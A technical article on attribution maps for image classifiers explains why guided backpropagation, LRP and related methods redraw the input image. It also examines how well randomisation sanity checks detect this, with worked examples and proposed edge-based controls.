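According to the theorem, the guided map is approximately the input image, but the last step of its proof assumes that all patches have the same length, which isn't true of a real photograph. The formula divides each patch by its length, so a dark patch comes out as strong as a bright one, and the map should look more like the photograph with its brightness evened out.

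The same calculation explains why the other two methods produce noise in this network. The plain gradient keeps negative class weights, so $V_{ij}$ averages to zero and the patches cancel. DeconvNet keeps only positive class weights but includes inactive filters, so $w_i$ averages to zero.

### Tests on random networks

Nie and colleagues tried this on a photograph of a tabby cat, using 256 random filters of 7 by 7 pixels. Guided backpropagation produced a recognisable cat, while the other two methods produced noise.

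Nie and colleagues then replaced the convolutional layer with a fully connected one, in which each of 4,096 hidden units has a weight for every value in the image. All three methods now produced noise. A 7 by 7 colour filter has only 147 weights, so 256 filters cover the possible directions in that space fairly well. A fully connected unit has 150,528 weights, and 4,096 random directions are far too few to cover a space that large. They estimate that for 3 by 3 colour filters, about a thousand filters are enough to keep the error below 0.1.

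Even on an image shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, a fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units reconstructed the input less well than a convolutional network with 64 filters. The number of units relative to the weights in each unit can't fully explain this, because the fully connected network had nearly six hidden units for every input value, while the convolutional one had fewer than half as many filters as weights in each filter. Overlap between patches probably helps the convolutional network. Its 7 by 7 filters move two pixels at a time, so about 12 patches cover each pixel, and their errors partly cancel.

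Max-pooling makes DeconvNet redraw the image too. A max-pooling layer keeps only the largest value in each small window, and the backward pass sends the signal only to the position that held it. An inactive filter outputs zero, so it rarely has the largest value, and pooling removes most inactive filters, much as guided backpropagation does. When Nie and colleagues added max-pooling to their random network, DeconvNet produced a recognisable cat instead of noise, while the other two methods were unaffected. This also helps explain why DeconvNet had failed for Springenberg and colleagues, whose network had no pooling. Pooling also removes some active filters, when a neighbour has a larger value, and keeps an inactive one when the window contains no active filter. Nie and colleagues think this may cause the odd textures in DeconvNet's pictures.

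Whether a backward pass redraws the input image depends little on the network's depth. In a VGG-16 with random weights, guided backpropagation and DeconvNet reproduced the photograph down to its fine detail, while the plain gradient was still noise.

### What training changes

Training makes the filters less random. First-layer filters mostly respond to edges, so they are inactive on smooth patches, which disappear from the guided map. Later convolutional layers remove more patches, often in the background. Nie and colleagues call the result partial image recovery, meaning the map contains the parts of the photograph that activated the convolutional layers.

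A guided map of a trained network therefore contains some information about the model. Nie and colleagues found that it looked similar to the output of a simple edge detector, except that it left out some of the background. The information isn't specific to a class, however. When they loaded trained weights one layer at a time from the bottom up, each convolutional layer removed more of the photograph from the map, but the final layers, which combine the features into class scores, made almost no visible difference.

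Their explanation is that all units in the first of these final layers send back nearly the same picture, so it hardly matters which ones a class uses. The direct evidence for this is weak. They show that two randomly chosen units have similar histograms of weights, but two units can have identical histograms and still have their large weights on quite different features.

The experiments on the maps themselves are more convincing. For each of 10,000 photographs, Nie and colleagues chose two classes at random, computed a map for each class and measured the distance between the two maps. The average distance was much larger for the plain gradient than for guided backpropagation or DeconvNet, in both trained and random networks. A random network has no meaningful evidence for any class, but its plain gradient maps were still far apart because any two noise patterns are far apart. A large distance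 therefore doesn't show that a method is faithful, although a small one is a bad sign.

They also used an adversarial example, an image with changes too small for people to notice that make a classifier give the wrong answer. Their trained VGG-16 recognised a panda in the original image but predicted "busby", a tall fur hat, after the changes. The plain gradient map changed a lot, while the guided and DeconvNet maps barely changed. This is only one image, and a plain gradient might change after a small disturbance anyway. Still, someone who saw only the guided maps would have no hint that the prediction had changed.

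### The rank-one argument

Another family of methods starts with the class score and divides it among the units of the layer below, then among the units below those, until it reaches the pixels. The best known is layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP. One common version, the $z^+$ rule, counts only positive contributions. If $a_i$ is the output of unit $i$ and $w_{ij}$ is its weight to unit $j$ in the next layer, unit $i$ receives

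$$r_i = \sum_j \frac{\max(a_i w_{ij},\,0)}{\sum_k \max(a_k w_{kj},\,0)}\; r_j$$

so each unit $j$ divides its share $r_j$ in proportion to what the units below contributed. Deep Taylor decomposition (DTD) and Excitation Backprop use this rule too.

Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020), in *When Explanations Lie*, point out that each step multiplies the shares by a matrix with no negative entries. Multiplying by many such matrices gradually erases the starting point. Suppose every layer has two units and uses the matrix

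$$\begin{pmatrix}0.7&0.4\\0.3&0.6\end{pmatrix}$$

For one class all the relevance starts at the first unit, and for the other it starts at the second:

| Layers passed | Class 1 | Class 2 | Gap in first value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1 | (0.70, 0.30) | (0.40, 0.60) | 0.30 |
| 2 | (0.61, 0.39) | (0.52, 0.48) | 0.09 |
| 3 | (0.583, 0.417) | (0.556, 0.444) | 0.027 |

After ten layers the gap is about 0.000006, and the two classes have practically the same map. Negative entries can prevent this. If we change the 0.4 to −0.4, the maps for the two classes after two layers are (0.37, 0.39) and (−0.52, 0.24), which are still more than 90 degrees apart.

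In the limit, the product of the matrices has rank one. It can then be written as $C = c\,\gamma^{T}$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are fixed vectors, and for any starting vector $v$

$$Cv = (\gamma^{T}v)\,c$$

The class affects only the number in brackets, which makes the whole map stronger or weaker. Software usually removes this difference by rescaling maps before display. The theorem requires the matrices to converge to a limit in which no column is zero or orthogonal to another. Convolutional layers converge more slowly than fully connected ones because each unit connects only to its neighbours.

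To see how quickly this happens in real networks, Sixt and colleagues replaced the relevance at a late layer with two different sets of random numbers and measured how similar the resulting signals became as they moved back toward the input. They used 200 images and five random vectors per image. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, nearly all the modified methods reached a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means the signals point in the same direction. Even in a network with only six layers, the similarity under the $z^+$ rule was within a millionth of 1. The maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same photograph were almost identical.

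DeepLIFT, which propagates differences from a reference input, was an exception because it lets positive and negative relevance affect each other. When Sixt and colleagues removed this interaction, DeepLIFT converged like the others. The plain gradient, integrated gradients and Grad-CAM don't have this problem.

Some researchers have tried to restore the differences between classes by changing the backward pass only in the last layers. One LRP variant keeps negative contributions in the fully connected layers but favours positive ones in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, this lets the class affect how strongly each area of the map is coloured, but the detail within an area still hardly depends on the class. FG-Grad-CAM, from the previous section, also passes importance down through positive weights, so its fine detail may have the same weakness.

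Sixt and colleagues suggest two reasons why so few people noticed. Nobody knows what the correct map looks like, so people can easily blame a strange one on the network. The usual test photographs also contain only one kind of object, which makes it hard to see that the map ignores the class. They add that in some uses it may not matter that the map doesn't depend on the later layers. For example, local features in a brain scan may be enough to predict Alzheimer's disease, and the scan contains no competing object.

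These problems now extend beyond images. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) notes that researchers also use attribution to correct models that rely on spurious cues and to locate components inside language models, so a misleading backward pass could lead to a bad repair. It also proposes comparing the routes relevance takes through the network instead of only the final maps, since two networks can produce similar maps through different routes.

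### The alignment account

The rank-one argument doesn't cover guided backpropagation. Its extra ReLU depends on the sign of the signal, so its backward pass isn't multiplication by a fixed chain of non-negative matrices. The image-recovery theorem covers guided backpropagation and DeconvNet but not LRP. *Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, March 2025) proposed a common explanation that covers guided backpropagation, the $z^+$ version of LRP, DTD and RectGrad, which keeps only signals above a threshold.

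They measure alignment between a map $R$ and the input $x$ with the cosine similarity

$$\alpha(R,x) = \frac{\langle R, x\rangle}{\lVert R\rVert\,\lVert x\rVert}$$

All of these methods drop some terms from the gradient in a way that increases the numerator. For guided backpropagation the reason is short. Ignoring biases, the overlap between the signal leaving a layer and the input to that layer is

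$$\sum_j a_j r_j$$

where $a_j$ is the output of unit $j$ and $r_j$ is the signal arriving there. ReLU outputs are never negative, so deleting the negative $r_j$ can only increase the sum. In the two-pixel example, the overlap for class A rises from 4 to 7. For class B it rises from −4 to 3, turning evidence against the class into a picture of the patch.

Zheng and colleagues' first theorem extends the image-recovery result to any random weights that are equally likely to point in every direction, including weights that aren't normally distributed. Their second theorem deals with depth. Once one layer has aligned its signal with the activity of the layer below, the signal is no longer independent of that activity, so the earlier proof doesn't apply to the next step. The second theorem shows that an aligned signal leads to at least as much alignment at that step as a random one. Its proof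 assumes that the weight vectors have equal lengths and are at right angles to each other. This is nearly true in a random network but less so in a trained one, and their trained VGG-16 was less well aligned with the input.

Zheng and colleagues also tested where their account differs from the earlier ones. Random weights drawn from a ring, which favours no direction, gave about as much alignment as normally distributed weights. Weights drawn evenly from −1 to 1 gave much less and distorted the colours. They argue that the older theory can't explain this difference.

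Their test against the rank-one argument is weaker. They claim the argument implies that no change to the top layers should alter the map, and they show that setting most of those weights to zero removes much of the picture. But the changes were extreme: in a fully connected layer, they kept only 0.25% of the inputs. The rank-one theorem also excludes matrices with zero columns or columns at right angles, and deleting nearly all the weights makes both more likely.

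This account helps explain why these methods can do well on deletion tests. Many active units respond to the high-scoring pixels, so hiding those pixels disrupts the network whichever class the map was supposed to explain. A good deletion score is therefore poor evidence that the map is specific to a class.

Zheng and colleagues view the maps more positively, arguing that they show the information a model uses from an image, not how much each pixel mattered. They started the backward pass from the activity at different layers of VGG-16 and found that colour disappears in the lower layers and most of the background disappears in the higher ones. This is a reasonable use for the maps, but it mainly supports the first of the opening section's three claims, that the model could see a region. "Uses" is too strong a word for a random network, which has learned nothing about what the photograph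 shows but still produces a map containing nearly all of it.

### Multiplying by the input

Gradient times input leaves the ReLU rules alone and adds the photograph at the end. The opening section used a model that sums its pixels, where every gradient is 1 and the product is the photograph. The effect doesn't depend on such tidy gradients. Suppose a row of a handwritten digit has the values 0, 0, 1, 1, 0, with ink as 1, and the gradients are the random numbers 0.3, −0.8, 0.5, −0.6 and 0.9. The product is

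$$0,\quad 0,\quad 0.5,\quad -0.6,\quad 0$$

Only the ink shows up in the map. If the software drops the signs of the attribution values, as it often does, the map looks like a fairly clean picture of the stroke. If it kept the signs, the stroke would appear in a mixture of two colours, which might at least make a reader suspicious.

Adebayo and colleagues multiplied each photograph by two unrelated sets of random numbers and compared the products, which stayed similar because the photograph dominated both. Gradients often look like noise, so a method that multiplies them by the input could return mostly the input. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) has an example in which gradient times input still shows a handwritten 3 for a model trained on randomised data.

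Integrated gradients has the same property, and it is easiest to see in a linear model, $f(x) = w\cdot x$. The gradient is $w$ everywhere on the line between the baseline $x'$ and the input, so the average along the line is also $w$:

$$M_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 w_i\,d\alpha = (x_i - x'_i)\,w_i$$

With a black baseline encoded as zero, this is exactly gradient times input. If the weights are random, the map is a noisy copy of the photograph, while the plain gradient is just noise.

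The derivation in the paper by Adebayo and colleagues has an extra $\alpha$ inside the integral, which wrongly halves the attributions to $(x_i - x'_i)\,w_i/2$. The halved attributions violate completeness, which requires them to sum to the change in score. For example, with $w = (2, -1)$, $x = (3, 4)$ and a baseline of zero, the score changes from 0 to 2. The correct attributions, 6 and −4, sum to 2, but the halved ones sum to 1. The error doesn't affect the paper's argument, because rescaling a map for display removes any constant factor.

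LRP without the restriction to positive contributions can also redraw the input image. Sixt and colleagues note that in a network with only linear layers, ReLUs and max-pooling, it is the same as gradient times input. It avoids the rank-one problem, but it still multiplies the gradient by the image.

### Edges from one random filter

Even the plain gradient can look like an edge detector without any training. Adebayo and colleagues analyse a network that applies one 3 by 3 filter to a grey image, passes the result through a ReLU and adds everything up:

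$$\ell(x) = \sum_{i,j}\mathrm{ReLU}\big((w*x)_{ij}\big)$$

Let $a_{ij}$ be 1 where the ReLU is active and 0 elsewhere. Away from the borders of the image, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_{ij}} = \sum_{p,\,q\,\in\,\{-1,0,1\}} w_{pq}\;a_{i+p,\,j+q}$$

where $w_{pq}$ is the filter weight $p$ rows and $q$ columns from the centre. So the gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine units around it are active. In a uniform area all nine are in the same state, and the gradient is constant. Near an edge some of them can switch, and the gradient changes.

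A single row of pixels is enough to check this. Let the filter weights be $w_{-1}=-2$, $w_0=1$ and $w_1=2$. The unit at position $i$ computes $-2x_{i+1} + x_i + 2x_{i-1}$. In this row the brightness rises from 1 to 3 after pixel 4 and is constant on either side:

| Pixel | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Unit active | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
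| Gradient | 1 | −1 | −2 | 2 | 3 | 1 |

The gradient is 1 in both flat areas, even though one is three times as bright as the other, and it differs from 1 only around the edge.

This seems to conflict with the result of Nie and colleagues, who got noise from the plain gradient of a random network. Their last layer gave each unit a random positive or negative weight, so the signals cancelled, whereas the network here adds the units up, which gives each one a weight of +1. Guided backpropagation therefore has no negative signals to remove and returns the same map as the plain gradient. With many random filters and the same summing, the plain gradient would redraw the image too.

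These edges are a borderline case of added structure. The gradient is correct, so the edges do reflect how the score would respond to small changes in the input. But they come from the network's design and a random filter, so they don't show that training taught the model to look for edges, let alone that it uses an object's shape. Adebayo and colleagues suggest that something similar may happen in networks with many convolutional layers, but don't prove it.

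### Guided Grad-CAM

Guided Grad-CAM tries to combine the strengths of two methods. Grad-CAM depends on the class but is coarse, and guided backpropagation is sharp but hardly depends on the class. Selvaraju and colleagues enlarged the first map and multiplied the two, pixel by pixel:

$$M_{\text{Guided Grad-CAM}} = M_{\text{Grad-CAM}} \odot M_{\text{guided}}$$

In the photograph of the dog on the sofa, Grad-CAM might give the whole area around the ear a value of about 0.8. The guided map shows the outline of the ear and the seam of the cushion behind it, so multiplying the two maps leaves both outlines at 0.8 times their strength. If we compute the maps for "sofa" instead, the area Grad-CAM highlights may shift towards the cushions. But the outlines will be nearly the same wherever the "dog" and "sofa" areas overlap, because they come from the guided map.

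The product is therefore class-specific only at the scale of the coarse map. The guided map adds the fine detail, much as a guide image does in joint bilateral upsampling, but here the network's filters select which parts of the photograph to copy.

Multiplying the guided map by the Grad-CAM map can also hide evidence. The guided map is close to zero on smooth areas, so the product is too, however strongly Grad-CAM highlights them. For the car classifier that relied on the highway, Grad-CAM might correctly highlight the road, but plain tarmac has few edges, so Guided Grad-CAM could leave most of it dark and show the lane markings and the lower edge of the car.

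## What do randomisation tests detect, and what do they miss?

If an attribution map stays the same after someone replaces all the model's weights with random numbers, it can't explain anything the model learned. Adebayo and colleagues based their 2018 sanity checks on this idea. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists their weight test as a measure of fidelity (faithfulness). Randomisation tests are good at catching maps that don't depend on the model at all, but they can easily miss a map whose broad pattern comes from the model and whose outlines come from the photograph.

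### The 2018 experiments

Adebayo and colleagues randomised weights in two ways. In cascading randomisation, they randomised the layers one after another, starting nearest the output, and recomputed the map after each layer until no trained weights remained. In single-layer randomisation, they randomised one layer and kept the trained weights in all the others, which shows how much a map depends on that layer.

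A separate test randomised the training labels, so that a picture of a 0 might have the label 7. A new network was trained on the shuffled labels until it gave the assigned label for more than 95% of the training images. It could only do this by memorising them, and on new images it did no better than guessing. A method that explains how a network recognises a 0 should give a different map for a network that never learned to recognise one.

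The main weight tests used Inception v3, a photo classifier that they randomised in 17 blocks, and two kinds of small network trained on handwritten digits or pictures of clothing. The label test used only the small networks. They compared the maps by eye and with four measures:

- Spearman rank correlation with the signs dropped, which measures whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of size
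- Spearman rank correlation with the signs kept
- SSIM, the similarity score from the MRI experiments
- HOG similarity, which compares the directions of edges in blocks of 16 by 16 pixels

Randomising a network's weights changed its plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps but barely changed the guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps on any network. Those two methods use a modified backward pass that reproduces the input image. In the most striking example, an X-ray from a contest to estimate children's ages from their bones, the guided backpropagation map looks almost the same whether the network is trained or has completely random weights.

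With shuffled labels, gradient and Grad-CAM maps again changed substantially. Guided backpropagation maps changed somewhat, but they still gave positive values to most of the digit, so a person could mistake them for a sensible explanation.

Adebayo and colleagues also ran an edge detector on the photographs, and its output closely resembled some of the attribution maps. Maps from guided backpropagation and its variants were the most similar to it by SSIM, and they also changed least under randomisation. When the researchers blacked out everything in a photograph except its edges, the maps from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM changed little. The researchers warn that people who see edges on the right object tend to read them as the reason for the prediction.

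They concluded that, overall, gradients and Grad-CAM pass, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM fail. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear because, by SSIM, its maps for the randomised Inception v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed. This is probably because smooth, mostly empty maps get a high SSIM even when their highlighted areas move.

### Why integrated gradients seemed not to change

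Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave mixed results. After several blocks of the model were randomised, a person could still make out the photographed bird in the attribution maps, and the correlation with the original maps stayed high when the signs of the attributions were ignored. When the signs were included, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised.

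An earlier workshop paper by Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, reported only that random and trained networks gave similar maps. Sundararajan and Taly (2018) replied that the similarity for integrated gradients on handwritten digits came from two choices in the analysis.

One was to include the black pixels, which always get zero attribution with a black baseline and make up nearly 80% of a typical digit image. Suppose a share $z$ of the pixels is zero in both maps and the other values have nothing to do with each other. In a large image, the rank correlation without signs is then

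$$\rho = \frac{3z}{3z + (1-z)^2}$$

because the two maps agree about which pixels rank lowest. If half the pixels are black, the correlation is 0.86, and at 80% it is 0.98. Two completely unrelated networks would therefore get a nearly perfect score.

The other choice was to ignore the signs. When Sundararajan and Taly left out the black pixels but still ignored signs, the correlation settled at about 0.4. Multiplying the digits by unrelated random numbers gave almost the same correlation, 0.424, because a bright pixel tends to get a large value in both products. When they kept the signs, the correlation fell to 0.

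The signs of the attributions and their sum also distinguish a trained network from a random one. In the trained network's maps, whole strokes of an 8 had the same sign, while randomisation broke them into positive and negative pieces. The sum, which equals the change in the class score, approached zero as the network lost what it had learned. Rescaling each map for display hides this change in the sum.

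The full 2018 paper reports the correlations both with and without signs, so the two groups now agree on the facts and differ only in emphasis. Sundararajan and Taly are right that the numbers depend on the model, and Adebayo and colleagues are right that people can't see this in the usual unsigned picture. The visual result matters more for added structure, because the outline of the digit comes from the input image whether the model is trained or random, and a signed correlation of zero doesn't remove it from the map.

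### Noise passes easily

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found that other tests rank the methods very differently from randomisation tests. They took 1,000 photographs, blurred the 30 regions that each map ranked highest, and measured how far the model's output fell. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP did much better than the gradient, gradient times input and integrated gradients. This raises the question of what a good randomisation score means, though it doesn't prove that guided backpropagation is faithful, because deletion tests favour maps that highlight active units whatever the class.

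Part of the answer is in the formula for SSIM, which contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance between matching patches of the two maps, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. If the maps are unrelated, the covariance is zero and only $C_2$ remains in the numerator. A method that ignored the model and drew fresh random noise each time would therefore get an excellent score. Adebayo and colleagues had seen the same effect in their calibration, where all four measures came out within 0.002 of zero when they compared gradient maps with random noise.

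Gradients in deep ReLU networks vary so erratically from pixel to pixel that they resemble noise. A plain gradient map may therefore change after randomisation because it depends on what the model learned, because it is noisy, or for both reasons.

In *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024) tried to remove noise from the maps before comparing them. Their Smooth version of the test adds slight random noise to the input 50 times, averages the 50 resulting maps, and compares the averages for the trained and randomised models. Gradient-based methods did worse on this version, as expected from Binder's argument, while guided backpropagation hardly changed. But the largest gap in SSIM between methods shrank only slightly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on VGG-16 and from about 0.50 to 0.46 on ResNet-18. The effect of noise is probably larger than this,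 because averaging 50 maps doesn't remove all the noise in them.

Their Efficient version avoids comparing two maps pixel by pixel. It sorts each map's values into a histogram and computes the entropy $\xi$, which is high when the values spread evenly over many bins. The score is the relative rise in entropy when the whole network becomes random:

$$\frac{\xi(\text{random}) - \xi(\text{trained})}{\xi(\text{trained})}$$

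This changed the rankings a lot and put guided backpropagation above the plain gradient. But it can't detect added structure, because a histogram doesn't record where the values are. Shuffling a map's pixels would leave its score the same. If randomisation left an outline exactly in place but made the values along it more varied, the score would still rise.

Hedström and colleagues also checked the tests themselves by measuring whether the results stayed stable under tiny disturbances and changed under large ones. One of the two repairs beat the original test in all 16 comparisons, sometimes by as little as 0.001, but no version scored above 0.74 out of 1. In some settings, the Efficient version still ranked a random map above Grad-CAM.

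### Random top layers leave a lot intact

Binder's other objection concerns cascading randomisation, which leaves the lower layers as trained until the end. If those layers don't respond to a pixel, the output can't depend on it, whatever the weights above them. A faithful map should therefore leave that pixel blank both before and after randomisation. Binder and colleagues randomised everything above the twelfth layer of VGG-16 and found that LRP maps still marked the outline of a fish and the contours of fingers, and did not mark a lake and some grass.

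Strong activations also tend to stay important. Suppose a unit receives signals from two equally large groups of units, and every signal in one group is at least ten times as strong as any in the other. Binder and colleagues prove that, with random weights, the weak group makes the larger positive contribution at most about 3% of the time. So places that strongly activated the trained lower layers will usually still dominate the map.

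Skip connections also limit how much a ResNet changes when a layer is randomised, because they carry the layer's input past it intact. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of ResNet-34, the 1,000 class scores stayed correlated with the original ones and the LRP map barely changed. The small change in the map was appropriate because the model itself had changed little.

These are good reasons not to rank methods by how quickly their maps change. Guided backpropagation still fails the test, because its maps also stayed much the same after complete randomisation, when no trained layers remained. Partial randomisation is also still useful. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised only the last three layers of VGG16, which combine features into class scores, and maps from SplitLRP, a version of LRP, stayed almost identical (HOG similarity of about 0.99, rank correlation of about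 1.00). Even if strong lower-layer activity explains this, someone who wants to know why the model chose one class over another learns little from such a map.

Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether randomisation has any effect on a map. Hedström and colleagues found some effect for every method they tried, including guided backpropagation, and concluded that all of the methods pass. So if any change counts as a pass, the test rejects almost nothing. Requiring a larger change means choosing a threshold, and the right one depends on the measure, the network and the amount of noise.

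### The images and the network matter too

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that the choice of images can make a good method fail a randomisation test. A picture of a handwritten digit contains nothing but the digit, so a map for a trained network should highlight it, and a map for a random network might reasonably do so too. The task would then make the maps similar even if the method depended on the model. ImageNet photographs could cause the same problem because they often have one centred object.

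They therefore designed tasks in which the correct map should look different from a random network's map. In one, they placed two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a ResNet18 to name only the object from one group of classes. The guided backpropagation map covered both photographs when the weights were random, but only the espresso after training. In another, they added a rectangle or circle to a digit and trained one network to name the shape and another to name the digit. Guided backpropagation again highlighted the object each network was trained to name.

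The evidence is only a few example maps, but they are enough to show that guided backpropagation sometimes depends on the model. They also fit the earlier finding that training removes parts of the photograph from a guided map. However, the result concerns which object appears in the map, and the outline of the espresso cup can still come from the photograph. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that the randomisation test may be too weak a requirement, since both the gradient and guided backpropagation pass their version.

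The network can matter more than the method. Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, tested networks that find and label several objects in a photograph. They inspected 15 images and gave each combination a score for how much its maps changed, with a higher score for more change:

| Detector | Guided backpropagation | Integrated gradients |
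|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 7 | 7 |
| SSD512 | 5 | 5 |
| Faster R-CNN | 1 | 5 |

EfficientDet has no ReLUs, so guided backpropagation has no ReLU signals to discard and reduces to the plain gradient. Guided backpropagation's good score on EfficientDet therefore doesn't support using it on networks with ReLUs. In Faster R-CNN, randomisation produced a checkerboard pattern that kept SSIM high for guided backpropagation even when the pattern shifted across the image. In this case, structure from the network's design affected the test.

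The SSD512 result is the most relevant to added structure. Padmanabhan and colleagues marked its randomised maps down for looking like the output of an edge detector, but still gave them 5 points because their texture and range of values had changed. Mucsányi and colleagues describe something similar in the 2018 pictures, where SmoothGrad passes although its map comes to resemble the output of a noisy edge detector rather than plain noise.

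*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) also repeated the weight test. On images, all the methods that leave the backward pass unmodified were sensitive to random weights. Randomising the last layer brought the rank correlation close to zero, and it stayed there as the rest of the network was randomised.

### A method can pass by design

Gupta and Arora, in *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks*, changed gradient times input so that it would pass randomisation tests. Their method computes a map for every class and compares them at each pixel. In the map for "dog", a pixel keeps a positive value only if no other class gives it a higher one, and a negative value only if no other class gives it a lower one. All other pixels become zero.

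In a random network with 1,000 classes, "dog" has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving a pixel the highest value and the same chance of giving it the lowest. The map keeps a pixel only in these two cases, so it keeps about 0.2% of them. (Gupta and Arora give half this figure, but their rule counts both cases.) In a trained network, the predicted class usually has a much higher score than the others, and since the pixel values sum roughly to the score, its map keeps far more pixels. Gupta and Arora's maps for VGG-19 became almost blank when any layer was random, while the maps for the trained network looked about as good as ordinary gradient times input.

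The competition is useful in itself because it removes pixels that support another class more strongly. But each remaining value in the trained network's map is still the gradient multiplied by the pixel. The method passes the randomisation test mainly because its map for the random network is blank, which doesn't show how much of the photograph remains in the map a user sees.

Tests of stability have the opposite weakness. In *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026) propose an index that includes how little an explanation changes when the model changes slightly. This part of the score is $1/(1+\Delta)$, where $\Delta$ is the average change in the explanation. They present the index as a complement to faithfulness tests, and it needs to be paired with them because an edge detector, which ignores the model, would score 1 for stability under model changes.

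The same caution applies to *A Super-pixel-based Approach to the Stable Interpretation of Neural Networks* (2024), which averages a map over groups of neighbouring pixels to make it less sensitive to randomness in training. Averaging can remove noise, but if the groups are computed from the photograph, their borders would be just as stable for a model that had learned nothing.

### A refined map can pass with its edges intact

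The tests above compare values, and a map's values can change completely while its edges stay put. The two neighbouring cells from the section on upsampling are enough to show this. The trained model gives them 0.2 and 0.8, and the guide image changes from dark to bright after pixel 3. Suppose that the randomised model gives the same cells 0.7 and 0.3. Joint bilateral upsampling then produces these maps:

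| Pixel | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Random model, same guide | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Trained model, new guide | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

The correlation between the first two rows is −1, the lowest possible, so the pipeline passes the randomisation test. But the edge is still after pixel 3 because of the guide.

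*Playing the Network Backward* found a real case of this when it tested LIME and KernelSHAP, which divide the photograph into superpixels (patches of similar colour) and estimate how much each one affects the output. After complete randomisation of VGG-16 and of ViT-B/16, a transformer-based classifier, the maps had a low rank correlation with the originals, but their HOG similarity was still about 0.86. Randomisation changed the patches' values but not their borders, because the borders came from the photograph.

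Randomisation tests can't detect whether maps follow the edges in an image unless they measure edges. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) presents SEAMS, a method whose maps can look like the output of an edge detector. It tested for this problem by randomising every weight and rerunning the whole pipeline on 100 photographs. The correlation between the trained and random maps was 0.278, and the overlap between the regions they selected was 0.042. This is good evidence that the model affects which regions SEAMS selects, but both maps could still follow the same edges. If one map selects a dog and the other selects the sofa right behind it, the two regions share a long border but have zero overlap.

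The choice of measure can also create the opposite error, making maps that changed after randomisation look unchanged. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a classifier's built-in maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.963, even though their rank correlation was negative and their top 10% of patches overlapped no more than chance would predict. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps with only positive values. For example, the two-cell maps (1.2, 0.8) and (0.8, 1.2) have a cosine similarity of 0.92, although they rank the cells in opposite orders.

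For maps that take their detail from earlier layers, the middle of a cascade is often more informative than the end. Englebert and colleagues report that Poly-CAM passes cascading randomisation. Its maps stop depending on the class soon after the first classifier layer is randomised, while other features disappear gradually. *Beyond Output Faithfulness* (2025) describes the same order for a different method, with whole objects disappearing before low-level edges, and attributes this to the early, edge-detecting layers being randomised last. It treats the gradual loss as evidence that the map depends on weights at many depths. That is reasonable, but an outline that remains after the class evidence has gone was not evidence for the class.

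### Two controls for a refined map

We can write a refined map as

$$\hat M = R\big(C(\theta, x),\; G\big)$$

where $C$ is the coarse map for a model with weights $\theta$ on photograph $x$, $G$ is the guide image, and $R$ is the refinement step. Normally $G$ is the same photograph as $x$, so nobody can tell which of the two routes an edge took. A tester can separate them by changing one at a time:

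- **Random model:** Randomise $\theta$, keep the photograph and the guide, and run the whole pipeline again.
- **Guide swap:** Keep the coarse map from the trained model and refine it with a different guide.

A mirror image of the photograph is a good new guide because it has the same textures and contrast, but most of its edges are in different places. A uniform grey guide has no edges. The model must not process the new guide, or the coarse map would change too.

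This procedure is our own and not an established test. *Playing the Network Backward* comes close to the random-model control. Fromme and colleagues did something close to a guide swap when they switched from a colour guide to a hyperspectral one, but they were enlarging an encoder's features, not attribution maps.

The comparison should measure where the edges are and ignore whether the map gets brighter or darker across them. One way is to compute the size of the change between neighbouring pixels, mark the 5% with the largest changes as edge pixels, and count how many lie within one pixel of an edge in the other map. In the table above, this overlap is 100% for the random model and zero for the new guide. HOG similarity with blocks of 16 by 16 pixels is less suitable, because an edge can move several pixels within a block without changing the score much.

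Some edges will coincide by chance, and the grid of cells can put slight bends in the same places in every map. The tester should therefore repeat both comparisons without the photograph's guidance, for example with bilinear interpolation, and look for overlap above that level. The tester should also record how strong the edges are before any rescaling, because even a nearly flat map has a strongest 5%.

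| Random model | Guide swap | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Edge stays | Edge moves | The guide placed the edge. |
| Edge stays | Edge stays | The edge comes from the drawing method or the network's design. |
| Edge disappears | Edge moves | The trained model supplied the contrast, but the guide placed the edge. |
| Edge disappears | Edge stays | The edge was already in the coarse map and depends on what the model learned. |

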